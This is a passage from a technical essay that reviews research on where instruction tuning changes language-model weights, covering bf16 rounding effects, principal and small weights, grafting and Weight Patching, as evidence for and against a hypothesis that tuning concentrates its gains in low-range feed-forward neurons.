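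The gain is the sum of many small contributions in the same direction, and we can estimate that sum from a large enough sample of them. Calling them "redundant" is slightly misleading because it suggests ten spare copies, whereas one group would supply only about a tenth of the effect without the tenfold scaling.

The argument applies to DPO and RLVR, where the predicted damage at p = 0.1 is about 2% or less, and to SFT models with small changes, such as those that Yu and colleagues tested. It doesn't apply to SFT on the scale of Olmo 3. This gap is serious because SFT probably supplies most of the instruction following. In the largest Tülu 3 model, the stages after SFT added only 3.6 points to the IFEval score. Whether the argument applies to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model that Martra pruned, depends on the ρ_sign of its total Δ, which anyone with both sets of weights could measure.

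A failure of random dropping also doesn't show that particular weights hold the gain. In the example with random signs, dropping failed even though every input contributed equally. MetaMath-llema-7B is better evidence that the gain is concentrated, because keeping a chosen half of the changes preserved most of the score, while keeping a random half preserved none.

Another limit matters more for Martra's hypothesis, which is about whole neurons, because DARE drops single weights. At p = 0.1, a neuron in Llama-3.2-1B keeps about 614 of its 6,144 changes, each multiplied by ten. If tuning had put all of its gains into low-range neurons, the remaining changes to each of those neurons would still have roughly the same combined effect, and the model would pass the test. Successful dropping therefore rules out that the gains depend on a few weights, but they could still depend on a particular group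 of neurons.

To test neurons, a researcher would have to drop all of a neuron's changes together. Deng and colleagues ran a related experiment in which they kept changes for only a random 5% of the inputs to a feed-forward matrix (for W_down, these inputs are the neurons), and only a fifth of the changes there. They report that DAREx improved on plain DARE by 40% in this setting, but because the neurons were chosen at random, the experiment can't show whether low-range ones matter more.

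## Do the changes fall on small weights or large ones?

Dropping changes at random treats all weights alike, so it can't show whether tuning mostly changes weights of a particular size. This matters for Martra's proposal because a neuron with a low range has no unusually large gate or up weights. If tuning mostly changed small weights, low-range neurons might receive more than their share of the changes. Several studies have compared the size of weights with how tuning changed them, and their results differ, partly because the tuning stages differ and partly because computers round large weights more coarsely than small ones.

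### The order of the weights in BERT

Two groups studied this in BERT in 2020. In *Compressing BERT*, Gordon, Duh and Andrews asked whether fine-tuning makes a model easier to prune. They tuned BERT on five language tasks and ranked its weights by size, ignoring signs, before and after. On average, weights moved by 0.8% to 4.1% of the ranking, depending on the task and the learning rate. A 4% move would take a weight from 59th out of 100 to 63rd. The largest weights moved least. Pruning by size therefore picked almost the same weights before and after tuning, differing by less than 6%.

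This doesn't mean large weights changed less. Most weights are crowded near zero, so a small weight overtakes many others when it grows a little. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04, which is close to BERT's. A weight of 0.01 that grows by 0.001 overtakes about 1.9% of all the weights, while a weight of 0.08 that grows by the same amount overtakes only about 0.3%.

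PPM scores neurons by their extreme weights, and in BERT, fine-tuning changed the size ranking of the largest weights least. If Llama-3.2's weights are as stable, PPM probably removed nearly the same neurons from Martra's base and tuned models. But BERT's tuning was short and narrow compared with Meta's, so the prediction is worth checking.

Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, started from the same stability. Because pretraining mostly determines how large a weight is, they reasoned, size is a poor guide to what a new task needs. Their rule scores a weight by its movement during tuning:

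S_ij = −Σ W_ij × ∂L/∂W_ij

The sum runs over the training steps. Each term is the SNIP product with its sign reversed, so it is positive when training pushes the weight away from zero. In one step, a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of −3 adds 0.06 to its sum, while a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.2 subtracts 0.10 from its sum. The rule would therefore prune the second weight first, even though it is 25 times larger.

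With only 3% of the weights left, movement pruning scored 76.3 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and pruning by size scored 54.5. The unpruned model scored 88.1. But pruning by size did better when more than 70% of the weights remained. One possible explanation is that light pruning mainly has to preserve what the model learned in pretraining, while heavy pruning has to keep what the task requires. Sanh and colleagues pruned during training, so the remaining weights could adapt, which makes their scores hard to compare with scores from pruning a finished model.

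### How many weights each stage changes

A simpler measure is how many weights tuning changes at all. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after each training stage. SFT left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers and matrices.

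They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance causes a problem with bf16, the 16-bit format in which most developers release their models. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.001 the gap is about 0.000008, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Above about 0.002, every gap is larger than the tolerance, so the method detects every change. It therefore misses changes only in small weights, which biases comparisons between small and large weights.

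*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a test of whether the two stored numbers are identical.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |
| Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, mixed subjects | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, maths | 53.8% |
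| Qwen3-14B-Base | RLVR, maths | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RLVR, maths | 91.7% |

The two Qwen3-14B rows give the fairest comparison because both runs started from the same model and reached similar maths scores. SFT changed about 81% of the weights and RLVR about 32%.

The better test accounts for only part of the drop in the RLVR figures. For the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B, Mukherjee and colleagues counted 81.4% of the weights as unchanged, while Shiromani found about 76% identical, so the correction lowers that figure by about five points. Most of the remaining gap between the two studies probably comes from the choice of models, since Zhu and colleagues included some very long training runs.

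Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the changed weights was enough to reproduce the results. They repeated a DPO run and a reinforcement learning run, but allowed only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. The new models did slightly better than the originals, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 after DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 after reinforcement learning. The researchers also report that all the weights in the new models matched those from the first runs to within 0.0001. That tolerance is loose for DPO, which typically moves weights by about a thousandth of their size, or 0.00001 for a weight of 0.01, so a model that had skipped the training altogether might match nearly as well.

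Training may also have acted on many of the weights that look unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the previously unchanged weights changed.

### What rounding hides

Rounding in bf16 explains this. Neighbouring values are between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight apart, and a change is kept only if it moves the weight more than halfway to the next value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) uses 1/256 of the weight as a rough threshold.

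Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the weight's size. A typical learning rate in reinforcement learning is 0.000003.

| Weight | Change needed to register | Result of one step of 0.000003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0.00004 | lost in rounding |
| 0.00077 | about 0.000003 | borderline |
| 0.0005 | about 0.000002 | registers |

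The median weight in Llama-3.2-3B has a magnitude of 0.012, and 96.5% of the weights are above the borderline. Miahi and Belilovsky ran reinforcement learning on five models, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and found that about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, so almost all the updates were too small to change the bf16 value in a single step.

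If the developer keeps a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, small steps add up in that copy. About 13 steps in the same direction move the weight of 0.01 by 0.00004, which is enough to change its bf16 value. Without the 32-bit copy, each step rounds back to the starting value, so the weight never moves.

Shiromani measured this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT and DPO directly in bf16, which is a common default.

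| Learning rate | Weights too large to move | Share of weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | above 0.00013 to 0.00026 | 99% |
| 0.000005 | above 0.0013 to 0.0026 | 90 to 91% |
| 0.00005 | above 0.013 to 0.026 | 36 to 46% |

Anyone who examined these models afterwards would find that tuning had changed only the small weights. That pattern would be real, but it would come from the number format and wouldn't show where instruction following belongs in a network. The runs at low learning rates also created a false link between how much a weight changed and how sensitive the model's outputs were to it. The link didn't appear when Shiromani kept the 32-bit copy.

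Some of this distortion remains even with a 32-bit copy, because developers usually round the finished model to bf16 before releasing it. If training moved every weight by 0.00002, only the weights below about 0.005 would show a change after rounding.

Shiromani found direct evidence of this by repeating the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice with a 32-bit copy of the weights. After rounding, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were identical to their starting values, compared with 47.9% in the released model. Rounding changed the update's leverage by only about 3%, so the hidden changes don't seem to have affected the outputs much, although they considerably affect a count of which weights tuning changed.

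SFT is less vulnerable to this because its changes are usually much larger. That also explains why it leaves so few weights unchanged.

### Principal weights

Besides a weight's size, Zhu and colleagues looked at its role in the overall structure of its matrix, which might also determine where changes end up. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. Adding up only the strongest few gives a low-rank approximation of the matrix. The principal weights are those at the positions where this approximation has its largest entries, ignoring signs.

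A large weight need not be principal, as three invented weights show.

| Weight | Part from the strongest patterns | Part from the rest | Principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.06 | yes |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | no |

Zhu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which altering the principal weights sharply worsened a model's reasoning. They found that the weights RLVR changed included fewer principal weights and more small weights than a random selection would. Many of the principal weights that RLVR did change were small, like the one in the middle row.

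They suggest that each step of reinforcement learning can alter the model's behavior only a little, so the updates avoid directions in which a small change to the weights has a large effect. Rounding then hides many of the smallest changes, which makes the updates seem to avoid those directions more than they do. They argue that rounding can't be the whole cause, because their training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights.

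That argument is weaker because the comparison still used bf16 values. Many principal weights are large, so they need a larger change before their bf16 values differ. Even if RLVR moved every weight by the same amount, fewer of the principal weights would appear to have changed. Repeating the comparison with the 32-bit weights would show how much RLVR actually avoids them.

In one layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, Zhu and colleagues rotated two of the attention matrices, which changed the individual weights but not what the model computes. They then ran RLVR again. In the rotated layer, the positions that changed overlapped with those from the original run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap stayed high in the untouched layers. The values of the pretrained weights therefore help determine which positions change. But the rotation also changes which weights are small, so rounding would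 also predict this result.

Zhu and colleagues have only indirect evidence for their other claim, that SFT targets principal weights. They show that SFT disturbs a matrix's strongest patterns much more than RLVR does, and they cite methods that do well in SFT by training the principal weights. They don't count how many principal weights SFT changed, but that count would reveal little. SFT changed 99.4% of all weights in the Qwen3-8B model, so it must have changed nearly all the principal ones, whether or not it targeted them.

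SFT's changes are much larger than RLVR's, so they would disturb the strongest patterns more even if they were not concentrated on those patterns. The study's mathematical limit on this disturbance grows in proportion to the size of the change. A fairer test would shrink the SFT update to the size of the RLVR update before comparing the two.

### Training only some of the weights

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning changed the right weights by choosing a set of weights in advance, freezing the rest and seeing how well the model learns. Counting the changed weights doesn't show this.

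Zhu and colleagues did this with RLVR on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They chose which weights to train using only the starting model, and averaged the scores on four maths tests.

| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
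| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the weights that were non-principal, small or both gave results close to those of training all the weights. It also came closest to the full run in how far the model's outputs drifted from the original model's during training. Training only the principal weights did worst on both measures.

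But the set covers nearly three quarters of the weights, and a random set of the same size scored only 0.9 to 1.5 points lower. After 500 steps, almost all of that lead came from the 2024 AIME, a contest with 30 problems. On the other three tests, the two models were within half a point. Small and non-principal weights may well be better to train, but the advantage is slight, and even the worst choice lowered the model's score by only three or four points.

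Rounding might also contribute to this result. The model computes its answers with the bf16 weights. If only large weights are allowed to change, rounding keeps more of the updates in the 32-bit copy from reaching the bf16 weights, and the model learns more slowly.

Training only the largest weights failed much more sharply in a study of SFT. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested whether super weights, single weights whose removal can raise a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude, would also be the best weights to train. They ranked the weights of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B by size and trained only between 100 and 8,192 of the largest on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions.

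Before this training, OLMo-1B answered 60.7% of the questions correctly and OLMo-7B 73.3%. Afterwards both scored about 25%, no better than guessing. Also training the neighbours of each chosen weight, up to 36,864 weights in total, didn't help. OLMo-1B improved to 64.2% when the researchers instead trained 4,096 random positions in the same W_down matrices, so the small number of weights doesn't explain the failure. The models depend so heavily on their super weights that changing only those weights seems to disrupt everything that relies on them.

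A weight can therefore be vital to a model and still be a bad place to store something new. This fits the idea behind Martra's hypothesis, that tuning makes its changes where they disturb the pretrained abilities least. But it doesn't show that those places are low-range neurons, since the random positions worked without anyone selecting for a low range.

The study also casts some doubt on the idea that extreme weights always matter most. In five other models, including Llama-3.2-1B, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect. But in the OLMo models, most of the very largest weights were in W_down, which PPM ignores, so this isn't a direct test of PPM.

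Training weights with low scores also worked in single runs on arithmetic with Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B, whether the score was weight size alone or a Wanda-style product of size and activity.

### Keeping the changes to large weights

There is also evidence in favour of large weights. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, wanted to keep what a model gains from tuning on one task without losing its general abilities. They tuned all the weights and then deleted some of the changes. Their score for a change is

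S = |Δ| − m × |Δ| / |W|

where W is the base weight and m is the average size of the weights in that matrix. The method keeps the changes with the highest scores. Rearranging the formula gives

S = |Δ| × (1 − m/|W|)

The part in brackets is negative whenever the base weight is smaller than average, so the rule deletes every change to a below-average weight before any change to an above-average one.

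Deleting changes to small weights first kept the whole gain on the tuned task and reversed the loss on general benchmarks. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, Llama3-8B scored 0.819 before tuning and 0.890 after it, but its average on four general benchmarks fell from 0.620 to 0.140. After the deletions, it scored 0.897 on RTE and averaged 0.624 on the general benchmarks.

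For this kind of tuning, the changes to small weights seem to have been mostly unnecessary for the task and may have harmed other abilities. RTE is a narrow task, so general instruction tuning may behave differently. But the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that tuning stores its gains in small weights.

### From single weights to low-range neurons

Even if the changes clearly fell mostly on small weights, that wouldn't establish Martra's hypothesis, because a neuron with a high range can still contain small weights. In the invented example used to explain PPM, neuron A had the higher range, with a few extreme weights and four that were 0.02 or smaller. Neuron B had the lower range, but all eight of its weights were at least 0.15. If tuning changed only weights below 0.05, all its changes would be in neuron A, which PPM keeps longer.

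The effect would probably be weak in real neurons, which have thousands of weights. Suppose the weights of two neurons follow bell curves with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.012. The second neuron's range would be about a fifth lower. If only changes to weights below 0.005 in magnitude registered, they would affect 26% of the first neuron's weights and 32% of the second's. So even a strict preference for small weights would produce only a mild preference for low-range neurons.

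The evidence that RLVR favours small, non-principal weights has little bearing on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, because Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 doesn't list RLVR, and in the open recipes SFT supplies nearly all of the total change in the weights. Rounding may still have hidden some changes in this model. Counting the weights that are identical in the base and tuned models would show how large this problem is.

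### A direct test on public checkpoints

The low-range hypothesis makes a prediction that anyone with both sets of weights can check without pruning or running a model. For each neuron, add up the squared changes to its gate, up and down weights, and divide by the total for the layer:

share_j = (‖Δg_j‖² + ‖Δu_j‖² + ‖Δd_j‖²) / Σ_k (‖Δg_k‖² + ‖Δu_k‖² + ‖Δd_k‖²)

The next step is to plot this share against the neuron's PPM rank in the base model, which should be used because tuning may have altered the extreme weights that determine a neuron's score. In Llama-3.2-1B, an even spread would give each of a layer's 8,192 neurons about 0.012% of the change. The 3,276 neurons with the lowest PPM scores, the 40% that Martra removed, would together account for 40% of it. If tuning concentrated its changes in these neurons, they would account for clearly more than 40%.

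Gordon et al., Zhu et al. and Huang et al. compared individual weights, so their results can't replace this plot. The calculation takes little compute because it mostly involves subtracting one file of weights from another, but several choices affect what it can show.

The most important choice is whether to measure a neuron's change in absolute terms or relative to its own weights. Suppose one neuron's weights have an L2 norm of 2.0 and tuning changes them by 0.04, while another's have a norm of 1.0 and change by 0.03. The larger neuron accounts for 64% of their combined squared change, but it changed by 2% of its norm, compared with 3% for the smaller one. Huang and colleagues found a similar disagreement between the two measures in Llama3-8B, where the weights with the largest absolute changes were often not those with the largest relative changes.

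The relative measure could easily mislead here. If Adam moved every weight by about the same amount, neurons with smaller weights would have larger relative changes, because the calculation divides by a smaller number. Low-range neurons often have smaller weights, so the plot would seem to support the hypothesis even though the absolute changes were about equal across neurons. The absolute share avoids this problem.

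It would also help to plot the down weights separately, since PPM ignores them, and to repeat the plot with neurons ranked by their L2 norm. If the pattern were just as strong under that ranking, it would apply to neurons with small weights in general, and range would have no special role.

Researchers can run the same calculation on the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 checkpoints and plot the SFT, DPO and RLVR changes separately. If a tilt towards low-range neurons appeared only in DPO and RLVR, it would suggest rounding, because those stages make the smallest changes. A tilt in SFT would be more interesting, because most SFT changes are large enough to survive rounding.

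A flat plot wouldn't quite rule out the hypothesis that tuning favours low-range neurons, because changes there could affect the model more than equally large changes elsewhere. A DPO update, for example, has far more effect than random noise of the same size. To test this, a researcher could compute Δ × g, the part of the SNIP score that comes from tuning, on instruction-following examples and add it up for each neuron. If low-range neurons had no more than their share of this total either, there would be little reason to believe the hypothesis.

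## Which layers, neurons and heads carry instruction following from one model to the other?

Adding up Δ for each neuron would test the low-range hypothesis most directly, but the published totals cover only whole layers or types of matrix. They show roughly where tuning changed the weights. To find out which of those changes matter for following instructions, researchers have to copy parts of the tuned model into the base model and see which behaviors transfer.

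### Where the weight difference is largest

Instruction tuning changed the feed-forward layers more than the attention layers in all three Llama pairs that Sun and colleagues compared (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B). In the 3B model, the gate weights stood out. Martra's proposal is about feed-forward neurons, so it is at least compatible with this pattern.

Other kinds of training leave different patterns. Yu, Ma and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token (*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, 2026). In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the training changed all the main types of matrix throughout the network, each by less than 0.14% of its size, and no type consistently changed the most.

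Training on a narrow task can instead concentrate the changes in one matrix. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) used LoRA to train a language model to plan lessons. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small low-rank change to each matrix. Between 75% and 93% of the squared change was in the output projection, the final matrix, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. The model had mostly memorised phrases. Of the 750 descriptions it wrote for the lessons it was meant to improve, 748 repeated a training phrase word for word. With more varied training targets, the output projection's share fell to between 41% and 80%.

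Two updates of nearly the same size can also change different parts of a model. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) tuned NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 to make fewer mistakes as a coding agent. They released one version in bf16 and another in a mixed format that stores many weights in 8 or 4 bits. The model combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information along the text in a running state. Its feed-forward part includes shared experts that process every token.

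| | bf16 version | Mixed-format version |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size of the change | 0.000031 | 0.000035 |
| Share in Mamba input projections | 52% | 78% |
| Share in shared experts | 43% | 0% |
| Share in attention | 6% | 12% |
| Share in other projections | – | 10% |
| Gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 8.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Gain on DeepSWE | 2.7 points | 3.0 points |

The mixed format stores the shared experts in 4 bits, and rounding would have erased such small changes, so the researchers left those weights alone. They attribute this version's smaller gains to its format's limits on which weights could change. But the two versions' gains differ greatly only on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On the other four coding benchmarks, the gains were similar, and the mixed version gained slightly more on two.

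Sandha and colleagues ran a more informative control. For the released bf16 model, they had rounded the weights at every training step so that training accounted for the rounding. They then trained a second update on the same data but rounded it only at the end. Both updates had a relative size of 0.000031 and changed about 2.6% of the tuned weights. The second model scored 63.5 on Terminal-Bench, about the same as the base model in the same set-up (63.3), while the released model scored 69.1.

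So only one of the two updates improved the model, although they were equally large and changed the same matrices. The size of Δ in part of a network shows how far training moved the weights there, but that movement may not contribute to the behavior of interest. DPO, by contrast, makes tiny changes that strongly affect the outputs. A map of Δ can suggest where to look, but finding out what the changes do requires an intervention.

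### Grafting single weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues made such an intervention in 2023, in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They called it grafting, and it copies a small set of weights from a tuned model into its base model:

θ_grafted = θ_base + m ⊙ Δ

The mask m has a 1 for every weight to copy and a 0 for all the others. The best mask of a given size gives the grafted model the lowest loss on the task. There are too many masks to try them all, and gradient descent can't adjust entries that can only be 0 or 1. The researchers therefore gave each weight a trainable score and used σ to turn it into a number between 0 and 1. They started with a mask of the weights that tuning had changed most, trained the scores while keeping both models' weights fixed, and then rounded the mask to zeros and ones.

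They tested this on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after tuning it on individual language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Copying about 0.01% of the weights, roughly ten thousand, recovered more than 95% of the tuned model's performance with no further training.

That set is remarkably small, but recovering 95% of the tuned model's performance means recovering less than 95% of its improvement over guessing. For example, if a tuned model gets 92% right on a task with two options, 95% of its score is 87.4%. Guessing gives 50%, so the graft has recovered about 89% of the improvement. The search also finds only one set that works, and because Δ is often redundant, quite different sets might work too.

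The tasks were much narrower than instruction following, and we can infer little about whole neurons from a mask of single weights. When the researchers trained one model on several tasks, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped. If the masks for different instructions also hardly overlap, there may be no single set of weights for following instructions.

### Using an internal direction as the yardstick

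In April 2026, Sun and colleagues applied copying to whole neurons and attention heads, a method they called Weight Patching. A benchmark like IFEval is too coarse to measure the effect, because copying one neuron out of hundreds of thousands will rarely turn a failed reply into a pass. They instead used the model's internal state to compute a score that could reflect a small step towards following an instruction.

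Each layer of the network adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream. Sun and colleagues ran the tuned model on prompts that contained an instruction, such as writing in capital letters, and on the same prompts without it. They recorded the running vector at a fixed position in each prompt, subtracted the second from the first, and averaged the differences:

v = average of [z(with instruction) − z(without instruction)]

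The subject of the prompt is the same both times, so it mostly cancels out, leaving a direction that represents the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues had used the same procedure to steer models.

The researchers calculated such a direction for every layer. To choose among them, they added each one to the base model's running vector at that layer and checked how much better the model followed the instruction. Middle or later layers worked best, and by default the researchers used layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model, 20 of 32 in the 8B model and 27 of 40 in the 13B model. The steered 3B base model did slightly better than the tuned model on two instructions, avoiding commas and adding a title, so the direction captures something the model uses, at least for these instructions.

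The yardstick F is the similarity between the running vector at the chosen layer and the direction v. The score of a component c is

E_w(c) = average of [F(base with c copied) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

This score is the recovered share from the discussion of transplants, but it uses similarity to v instead of a benchmark score and is averaged over prompts that contain the instruction. If the similarity is 0.20 in the base model, 0.70 in the tuned model and 0.21 after copying one tuned neuron into the base model, that neuron scores 0.01/0.50, or 2%.

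Sun and colleagues copy all of a neuron's weights, but for an attention head they copy only the query weights, which help determine which tokens the head attends to, and the output weights, which determine what it adds to the layer's output. In the two Llama 3 models, several heads share their key and value weights, so copying those would alter several heads at once. The omitted weights make up a quarter of the attention weights in Llama-3.2-3B. If tuning made useful changes to them, the method can't attribute those changes to any head, which biases the comparison somewhat towards neurons.

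### Estimating the score from gradients

Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 229,376 neurons. Copying each neuron in turn takes a little over a day on three graphics cards, and in the larger models it takes days or weeks. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate the score with a gradient:

estimated score(c) = average of [Σ Δ_p × ∂F/∂θ_p] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

The sum is over the weights p in the component. Each term multiplies a weight's change by the gradient, which is how quickly F rises as that weight increases. One calculation gives the gradients for every weight in the network, so the researchers can score all the components together.

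This is the Δ × g product that separates the effect of tuning from the effect of pretrained weights, except that g here is the gradient of the similarity F in the base model. It is therefore close to the per-neuron measurement needed to test the low-range hypothesis, but the scores still have to be compared with each neuron's range.

The estimate assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size, which is only approximately true. To check the estimate, Sun and colleagues compared its top-ranked components with those ranked highest by actual copying, averaged over six instructions.

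| Model | Time to copy every neuron | Time to estimate | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Top 20 heads in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% | 66% |

A random list of 1,000 neurons would share less than half a percent of its entries with the list that copying would produce, so the estimate is much better than chance. But in the two larger models it misses about half of the neurons that copying would have picked. Sun and colleagues use it only to find candidates, then test the best ones by copying.

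### Early neurons, middle heads and later neurons

The main experiments cover six of IFEval's 25 instruction types: avoid commas, include a title, divide the reply into sections, wrap it in quotation marks, highlight a number of passages, and write only in English capitals. The capitals instruction is the running example, and Llama-3.2-3B is the main model.

On that instruction, the components with the highest E_w were mostly neurons in early layers. Switching off the top-ranked early neurons as a group made the tuned model much worse at writing in capitals, and copying them into the base model recovered much of that ability. The heads in the middle layers were necessary but not sufficient, as in the earlier example. Sun and colleagues conclude that these heads only collect and route a signal that the early neurons create.

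The attention patterns fit this account. In the tuned model, the important heads attend much more to the words of the instruction than random heads do, and much more than the same heads do in the base model.

Later neurons then seem to turn the signal into text. Components after the chosen layer are scored by how close the next-token probabilities come to the tuned model's. Switching off the highest-scoring later neurons quickly destroyed the behavior, and copying them into the base model restored much of it. When the researchers mapped these neurons' weights to vocabulary, they found words and symbols related to the instruction, such as words about capital letters.

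Removing later neurons did damage roughly in proportion to the number removed, whereas removing early neurons made the behavior collapse abruptly once enough were gone. No single early neuron accounted for the behavior, so ablating them one at a time would make each look dispensable, much as Qin and colleagues found for the few positions that a whole model depends on.

Sun and colleagues also copied one part of each neuron at a time. Rankings based on the gate weights alone or the up weights alone agreed fairly well with the ranking for whole neurons, but rankings based on the down weights agreed much less. Copying the gate and up weights together restored the most. So for these instructions, tuning seems to have mainly changed when neurons become active and how strongly. This slightly supports PPM, which also uses only the gate and up weights. However, PPM measures the range of those weights,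 and these experiments don't show whether neurons with useful changes have a low range.

Copying only the top 5% of heads and neurons (34 heads and about 11,500 neurons in the 3B model) into the base models recovered a substantial part of the tuned models' accuracy on the six instructions. Random sets recovered much less in the researchers' other tests, so the gain doesn't come just from copying a lot of weights.

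Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge models that different developers had tuned from Llama-2-13B. For each component, the merge gave more weight to the version with the higher score. A coding model and an instruction-following model merged this way scored 54.0 on IFEval, compared with 40.3 for a plain average of the two. The method also beat the plain average on IFEval in the other three combinations. This suggests that the scores carry useful information beyond the internal direction that defines them, though the evidence would be stronger if the comparison included a merge with the scores shuffled among the components. The score of 54.0 is also higher than the 35.5 that the instruction-following model scored on its own, so the method must do more than preserve the right components.

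### Why activation patching picks out different parts

Activation patching is the older method for finding important components. Sun and colleagues gave both models the same prompt and inserted the output of one component in the tuned model into the base model's run, without changing the base model's weights. They then measured the same similarity to the direction v. On the capitals instruction, this method ranked heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons highly, and its top-ranked components had little in common with those from Weight Patching.

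Activation patching and Weight Patching give different results because a component's output depends on its inputs as well as its weights. Suppose tuning changed 500 early neurons, each of which adds a little to a signal, and a single head in layer 12 with unchanged weights collects that signal. Inserting the head's output from the tuned model into the base model supplies most of the signal, so the head gets a high score under activation patching. Weight Patching copies weights instead, so each neuron gets a small positive score and the head, whose weights are the same in both models, gets zero.

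Activation patching is therefore good at finding bottlenecks through which a signal passes. It is a poor guide to where tuning wrote its changes.

Weight Patching has its own bias against later components, because it copies each component into a base model that has none of the other changes. A head in layer 20 might have learned to use a signal that only the tuned model's early neurons produce. Copied alone into the base model, the head would lack this signal and score close to zero, even if its changes are essential. Early components don't have this problem, because they receive nearly the same input in both models. The method would therefore favour early layers even if the important changes were spread evenly over the network. Reverting later components to their base values in the tuned model, where the signal is present, would show how many important ones the method misses.

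The researchers linked the two methods by working backwards from the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. For each head, they looked for the 200 neurons whose weight changes contributed most to what the head needed. The overlap between these neurons and those found by Weight Patching averaged 35% in the 3B model over all 20 heads and the six instructions, and 54% for the best head on each instruction. The figures were similar in the larger models.

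This supports the idea that early neurons feed the middle heads, but the two lists are not independent. A neuron's gradient score sums its effects on F along every route through the network. Working backwards from a head uses the same weight changes but counts only the routes through that head. The lists would therefore overlap somewhat whatever the true mechanism was.

### Limits of the evidence from Weight Patching

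Sun and colleagues chose these six instructions because they could find a reliable direction for each one, and left out the other types because their directions were too weak. The network probably also handles instructions with clear directions in a compact way. Length limits, required keywords or requests for a particular language might depend on many weaker signals, or on no single direction. The sequence from early neurons to heads to later neurons may hold only for instructions like these six, which are all about format.

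Even among the six, the capitals instruction gives the clearest results, so the running example alone gives too neat an impression. In the 3B model, the best head's overlap in the backward search was 78% for capitals and 71% for quotation marks, but only 41% to 49% for the other four.

The basic pattern seems to extend beyond one model. The researchers found a similar division between neurons and heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B and, for the capitals instruction, in Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models. This matters because Meta had already pruned Llama-3.2-3B, but not the larger Llama models.

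The neurons are mostly specific to one instruction. In all three Llama models, the lists of top components for the six instructions had few members in common. When the researchers copied the 2,000 best early neurons for one instruction into the 3B base model and tested the model on all six, the neurons usually helped most with the instruction used to choose them. They often helped somewhat with others, so the sets are not completely separate.

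Instruction following may therefore be stored in many partly overlapping sets of neurons, one for each kind of instruction, rather than in a single set. Martra's proposal could still be right if most of these sets consisted of low-range neurons, but we can't tell from a total IFEval score whether they do. A simple first check would be to take the neurons with the highest E_w for each instruction and look up their PPM ranks within their own layers. If range made no difference, about 40% of them would rank in the lowest 40% of their layers.

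### Do the base and tuned models use the same neurons?

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared the neurons that respond to a task before and after tuning. For each task, they ran two contrasting sets of prompts through the base and tuned versions of two models. For each version, they listed the 200 neurons whose average activation differed most between the sets. They then counted the neurons that appeared in both versions' lists for each model.

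| Task | Llama-3.2-1B: in both lists | Qwen2.5-3B: in both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request | 17 of 200 (8.5%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
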